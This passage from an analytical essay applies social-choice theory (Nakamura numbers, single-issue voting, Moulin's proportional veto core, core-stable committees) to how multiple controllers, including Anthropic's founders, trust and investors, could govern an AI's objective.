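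Two technical measures in the proposal would give members power that does not depend on their votes. Every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before the AI's model weights could be decrypted. A founder who lost a vote on the model spec could still shut the data centres down, and any four founders could block decryption. The Nakamura number of the voting rule doesn't reflect these threats, although they could affect what members propose.

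### Founders and trustees at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides control among its founders, a trust and its investors. According to *Anthropic IPO*, a Financial Express article about the company's stock market prospectus, a company called Founder LLC will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the public's shares will have the other 49.9%.

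Founder LLC controls 50.1% of the votes, so it wins every simple majority vote. If it were one person, that person's favourite would be stable in any number of dimensions. But it has seven members with one vote each, and as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, any four of them decide how it votes. The public shareholders can never change the result, and Freixas and Kurz show that such *null players* do not affect the Nakamura number. The rule is therefore a simple majority of seven people, which has a Nakamura number of 3 and guarantees stability in only one dimension.

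So a veto guarantees a stable objective only if its holder prefers one objective to all others. A government or company that settles its own position by majority vote may have preferences that cycle, and the cycle would then carry over to the joint project. The United States could have the same problem under the proposed treaty if Congress and the president disagree about how it should vote.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* lists the election of some directors among the matters Founder LLC votes on. Its votes are not directly about Claude's objective. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be independent of the company, elects a majority of the board. The Trust is intended to have five trustees, who would also have a Nakamura number of 3 if they decided by simple majority. Requiring four of the five to agree would raise the number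 to 5.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a provision that lets a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, with a required share that rises over time. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement altogether. For any such threshold, the weighted bound gives a number of dimensions in which stability is guaranteed, regardless of who owns what. A threshold of 75% would guarantee stability in at least two dimensions and one of 85% in at least five, but at 85% any investor with more than 15% of the votes would have a veto.

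The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees agree. Employees' votes on such special matters are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. If the founders and the employees must both approve, the Nakamura number is at least the founders' 3, whatever weights the employees have. It could be higher if the employees needed a large supermajority among themselves, but without knowing their weights and threshold, we can guarantee stability in only one dimension.

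## Limiting what can be proposed, and grading the power to block

Under the fifth premise of the argument for near-unanimity, controllers can propose any package of changes to the AI's objective. A charter could instead limit each proposal to one issue. Simple majority rule can then be stable however many issues there are, as long as the controllers keep to the restriction. A more radical alternative is to drop the quota and give every group of controllers the right to block a share of the possible objectives in proportion to the group's size.

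### One issue at a time

The political scientists Gerald Kramer, in 1972, and Kenneth Shepsle, in 1979, analysed voting on single issues. This works best if preferences are *separable*, which means that a controller's favourite level on one issue does not depend on the levels of the others. Euclidean preferences are separable. Partner B, for instance, wants a speed of 1 at any level of openness. With separable preferences, each issue is a one-dimensional vote in which no alternative can beat the median position. When every issue is at its median, no single-issue proposal can pass, even with a thousand issues and a threshold of only 51 votes out of 100.

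Suppose partner A's ideal objective is (0, 0), B's is (1, 0) and C's is (0, 1), where the first number is speed and the second is openness. The median on each dimension is 0, so the stable objective is (0, 0), A's favourite. Only B wants more speed, and only C wants more openness. But B and C both prefer the package (0.4, 0.4), which is 0.72 from each of their ideal points, while (0, 0) is 1 away. If the charter allowed packages, this one would win by two votes to one.

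B and C could also get around the ban by trading votes. C votes to raise speed to 0.4, despite disliking the change, and in return B votes to raise openness to 0.4. C has to trust B, because after the first vote B would rather leave openness at 0. Even if B keeps the promise, A and B would both gain from lowering openness afterward. The ban therefore works best among partners who can't make binding promises.

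Banning packages can also keep an objective in place when every partner would prefer the same alternative. Suppose three partners set weights for speed, openness and privacy, and each wants a weight of 1 on a different value and 0 on the rest. The median preferred weight for each value is 0. Every partner would prefer (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) to (0, 0, 0), but no proposal to change just one weight from 0 gets more than one vote.

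Miller describes a similar conflict when each issue is a yes-or-no question. The table applies his example to an AI with five controllers.

| Should the AI's owners... | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| publish its results? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| keep records of its conversations? | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| accept military work? | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Each question passes by three votes to two. But controllers 3, 4 and 5 each lose on two of the three questions. If they care equally about all three, they would prefer no on everything to yes on everything, so a package vote would reverse all three decisions. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called this the "frustration of the majority by fulfilment of the majority's will".

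### Who defines the issues

The charter must define what counts as one issue, and that definition can determine the outcome. For example, the partners could vote on the sum of the weights for speed and openness and on the difference between them, instead of voting on each weight separately.

| Partner | Speed | Openness | Total | Speed minus openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
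| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a total of 1 and a difference of 0, speed and openness are both 0.5. This result is now halfway between the ideal points of B and C, although the partners and their possible objectives haven't changed. When packages are allowed, describing the objective differently doesn't change any votes.

An AI's objective has no natural list of issues, so whoever writes the list has a lot of power. Retraining a model to work faster may also make it less careful with private data, in which case a vote on speed is also a vote on privacy. If the weights must add up to 1, no proposal can change one weight alone. The charter could name one weight to offset changes in the others, but the choice of that weight would also favour some controllers.

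Linked preferences make the order of votes matter. Suppose one partner cares only that speed and openness are equal, because a faster AI needs more outside scrutiny. A second wants both to be 0, and the third wants both to be 1. If the AI starts with speed at 0.2 and openness at 0.6, a vote on speed raises it to 0.6, while a vote on openness lowers it to 0.2. After either vote the two weights are equal, and no further single-issue proposal can pass. Whoever schedules the votes therefore chooses between (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.2).

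Even if a controller's favourite level on one issue depends on the levels of the others, a stable objective exists when preferences are continuous and convex, the issues can vary independently, and each controller has one favourite level on each issue once the others are fixed. The median favourite level on each issue then changes continuously with the objective. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one objective matches the median on every issue, given its levels on the others, and no single-issue vote can change it.

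### A shortlist

Controllers could also limit proposals to a shortlist. The safe quota then depends on the length of the list, as in Nakamura's theorem, however many dimensions the objective has. With two options, a simple majority is enough.

But whoever writes the shortlist can decide the outcome. The partners' majority votes formed a cycle among (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), and leaving any one of these off the list makes one of the other two the stable choice. Leaving out (0.5, 0) makes (0.5, 0.5) win, leaving out (0, 0) makes (0.5, 0) win, and leaving out (0.5, 0.5) makes (0, 0) win.

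### The proportional veto core

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a rule that limits no proposals and has no quota. A coalition with a share s of the voters *blocks* an option if its members agree that more than a share 1 − s of all options are better. A coalition of 30% must therefore agree on more than 70% of the options, and a coalition of 60% on more than 40%. The *proportional veto core* is the set of options that no coalition blocks. Under simple majority rule, the 30% could not block anything, and the 60% could block an option by agreeing on a single better one.

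Suppose the options are all the points in the partners' square, and equal areas count equally. B is a third of the voters, so B alone can block an option if B prefers more than two thirds of the square to it. B prefers about 79% of the square to A's favourite, (0, 0), and can therefore block it. Nobody can block the centre of the triangle, (0.33, 0.33). A and B both prefer some points to it, such as (0.33, 0), but these points cover only about 5% of the square, and a pair needs more than a third. The other pairs jointly prefer no larger an area to the centre, and no point is better for all three partners. Under majority rule, two partners could replace the centre, as they could any other point.

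Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, make blocking slightly harder. In their approximate version, to block an option, a coalition must prefer more than a share 1 − s + ε of the options to it, where ε is a small positive number. Some option always survives, in any number of dimensions. To see why, let the n voters take turns striking out the options they like least among those that remain, each removing a share (1 − ε)/n of the total. A share ε of the options is left at the end.

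Now suppose a coalition of 30% could block one of the survivors. Its members would all like that survivor less than every option in some set with a share of more than 70% + ε. They cannot have struck out anything in the set, because the survivor was always available and they liked it less than anything there. So the options they did strike out, a share of 30% × (1 − ε), all lie outside the set. The two shares add up to more than 100%, which is impossible. The same argument works for a coalition of any size. The proof does not use convexity or distance, so it covers preferences that Greenberg's theorem does not.

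Without ε, every option may be blocked if there are infinitely many. In an example by Chooi and colleagues, options 1, 2, 3 and so on have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and every voter prefers higher numbers. All voters together block every option, because the next one is better and has a positive share. If ε is 1%, options 7 and above survive, because the options better than any one of them have a combined share of less than 1%.

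According to Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Moulin showed that blocking power in proportion to size is the most that coalitions can have if some option must always survive. If each of 100 controllers could block noticeably more than 1% of the options, and each disliked different ones, they could together block everything. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, add that no smaller core of this type is guaranteed to contain any options.

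### How to count the options

The rule requires a way to measure what share of the options a coalition prefers. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) apply the rule to an AI's policies. They describe each policy by how often the AI takes each action in each state, and they measure shares by volume. With n controllers, each in turn removes roughly 1/n of the volume, the part they like least. The AI then adopts the remaining policy with the highest total benefit. They show that an approximate veto core always exists and that a computer can find a policy in it efficiently. Their experiments compare other voting rules, not this one.

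Alamdari and colleagues also prove that every controller prefers the average of all possible policies to at least 36.8% of them. This follows from Grünbaum's inequality, which also gives the bound for an even spread of voters. So a coalition of up to 36.8% of the controllers cannot block the average policy. For a language model, however, the average policy would produce gibberish, and so would almost any policy picked at random.

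This makes volume a poor measure for such a model. Suppose 99% of the possible policies produce gibberish, and every controller considers them worse than any sensible policy. Any policy that a coalition prefers to a sensible one must then be in the other 1%, so the coalition can block a sensible policy only if it has more than 99% of the voters, which is again near-unanimity. A smaller group's veto covers too few policies to rule out more than the gibberish. Alamdari and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from the definition.

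Chooi and colleagues instead measure an option's share by the probability that some agreed source of proposals, such as a language model, would produce it. In their example, a model asked to summarise a group's views writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. A minority slightly larger than 1% can then block the insults.

Changing the distribution of drafts can also reverse the outcome. Suppose 60 controllers prefer every cautious constitution to every fast one, and the other 40 have the opposite preference. To block a draft, the 60 must prefer more than 40% of the drafts to it, so they can block every fast draft if half of the drafts are cautious. If only 30% are cautious, the 60 can no longer block the fast drafts, but the 40 can block every cautious one because they prefer the other 70% of the drafts to it. A controller who can influence the source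 of the drafts can therefore change the outcome without changing anybody's vote.

Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the distribution that proposals are drawn from broadly acceptable. They suggest drawing proposals from a language model that has had only its initial training on text, since such models seem more politically moderate, or writing proposals from the perspective of randomly chosen voters. But controllers who disagree about the AI's objective may disagree about the source of proposals for the same reasons.

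Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, studies what happens when options have unequal weights. If voters rank m options by distance and all options have the same weight, the total distance from the voters to an option in the veto core can be up to 2m − 1 times the total for the best option. If each option's weight is its share of first choices, the limit is 3 times, the best guarantee that any rule without randomness can give from rankings alone. But an option that nobody ranks first then has no weight, so even a unanimous preference for it over another option can't block that other option. Rossi fixes this by adding a tiny weight to every option.

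### Finding an option by asking voters

Nobody can ask controllers to rank an infinite number of objectives. Chooi and colleagues therefore draw a random sample of options, pick a voter at random, and ask that voter to remove the worst option in the sample. They repeat this with a new random voter each time until one option is left. With high probability, it is in the approximate veto core for all voters and all options. The number of options and of questions needed is of order

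(1/ε²) log(1/(εδ)),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. It does not depend on the number of voters or the number of dimensions.

For an ε of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, their formula gives a sample of about 10,800 options. If voters can only compare two options at a time, repeatedly finding the worst option would take about 58 million comparisons. People could not make that many themselves, so in practice a model would have to predict their answers.

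No method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose half the voters prefer X to Y and the other half prefer Y to X. When ε is 10%, only X survives if the source produces X slightly more than 60% of the time, and only Y survives if it produces X slightly less than 40% of the time. Telling these sources apart is like testing a coin for bias, and the number of draws needed grows with 1/ε². The same argument applies to questions when the voters are almost equally divided. A random sample of only 30 options would contain one from the approximate veto core 95% of the time, but the controllers would not know which one.

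### Tests with generated statements

Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on small samples of voters and political statements. For each of six topics, a language model played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each one and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The voting rules used only 20 of these voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers calculated the smallest ε at which the winning statement would be in the veto core for all 100 voters and statements. A value of zero means no coalition could block it.

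A method by Ianovski and Kondratev that always picks an option from the sample's veto core had average values between 0% and 0.14%. On abortion it scored 0.08%, compared with 0.75% for the Borda count and 1.08% for the majority-based Schulze rule. Choosing the statement with the most first-place votes scored 8.65%, worse than choosing at random, which scored 6.09%. The Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts group statements to help people find common ground, uses the Schulze rule.

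The Borda count came second on every topic. Training on human comparisons roughly imitates a Borda count, so it may also tend to avoid polarising answers. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies of one answer can change the scores of all the others, so the result of this training depends on which answers are sampled.

The researchers also let a language model write a new statement instead of choosing an existing one. The table gives the average values for abortion, first with voters of all kinds and then with conservative voters only.

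| Method | All kinds of voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto core of the sample | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| Model that knows only the topic | 1.03% | 27.75% |
| Model that sees the 20 statements | 0.55% | 23.13% |
| Model that also sees the voters' rankings | 0.30% | 19.80% |
| Model that sees descriptions of the 20 voters but no statements | 0.30% | 10.65% |
| Random choice of statement | 6.09% | 17.51% |

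For a mixed population, the common ground the model proposed was close to the veto core. For conservative voters, it was sometimes worse than a random choice, even when the model was given their rankings. Controllers who ask an AI to propose a fair compromise should therefore check the result with a voting rule. But all the voters in these experiments were simulated, and real people may disagree in other ways.

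Dong and colleagues adapt the veto core to the question of what an AI or a government may do at all. In one of their examples, almost all voters approve of almost all options, but the only option in Moulin's core is one that nobody approves of. In their version, voters cannot help block options they approve of. They also propose a variant in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many voters approve of that option. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) extends the veto core to collective rankings.

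### When a majority can change the rules

Single-issue voting and the veto core protect an objective only while the controllers keep those rules in place. Suppose any two of the three partners can amend the charter. If the AI's objective is (0, 0) under single-issue voting, B and C can lift the ban on packages and then vote for (0.4, 0.4). If the partners have chosen (0.33, 0.33) from the veto core, A and B can abolish the veto procedure and then vote for (0.33, 0). Either amendment returns the partners to majority voting without a core.

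An objective is safe from amendments only if no coalition large enough to amend the charter would prefer another objective. This is the definition of the core, except that the quota for amendments replaces the quota for changing the objective. To guarantee stability in d dimensions, the charter must require more than d/(d+1) of the votes for an amendment or give some player a veto over amendments.

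Requiring near-unanimity only for charter amendments is less restrictive than requiring it for every change. A hundred controllers could require unanimous consent to amend their charter and still adjust the AI's objective on each issue with 51 votes. This works only if they cannot ignore the charter. If a majority hold copies of the AI and the computers to retrain it, they can replace its objective without amending the charter.

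### Several AIs instead of one

Groups that cannot agree on one AI could run several. A different notion with a similar name, *core stability*, applies to this case. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) studies elections in which voters choose a committee with k seats and each voter approves of some of the candidates. Each group of voters is entitled to a share of the k seats equal to its share of the voters. A committee is core-stable if no group could use only the seats it is entitled to and choose another committee in which every voter in the group approves of more members.

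In an AI version of one of their examples, six controllers will run three systems and have five designs to choose from. Controller 1 approves of designs 1, 2 and 3, controllers 2 and 3 approve of designs 2 and 4, controllers 4 and 5 approve of designs 2 and 5, and controller 6 approves of designs 4 and 5. Choosing designs 1, 3 and 5 is not core-stable, because controllers 2 to 5 would all be better off with designs 2 and 5, and as four of the six controllers they are entitled to choose two of the three systems. Choosing designs 2, 4 and 5 is core-stable.

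With a single system, only all the controllers together are entitled to choose a replacement, so core stability reduces to unanimity. A quota rule lets a large enough coalition choose the AI for everybody, whereas core stability lets a group choose only its own share of the systems. Berker and colleagues note that AI alignment researchers have suggested using such groups to decide when to build separate AIs.

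Nobody knows whether a core-stable committee always exists. Berker and colleagues confirmed by computer that one exists for up to seven candidates, and cite a proof by Peters for committees of up to eight seats. Even if one always exists, separate AIs can settle a disagreement only if each group cares mainly about its own AI. This could work for companies that want different office assistants, but not for governments that disagree about whether any AI should run weapons.
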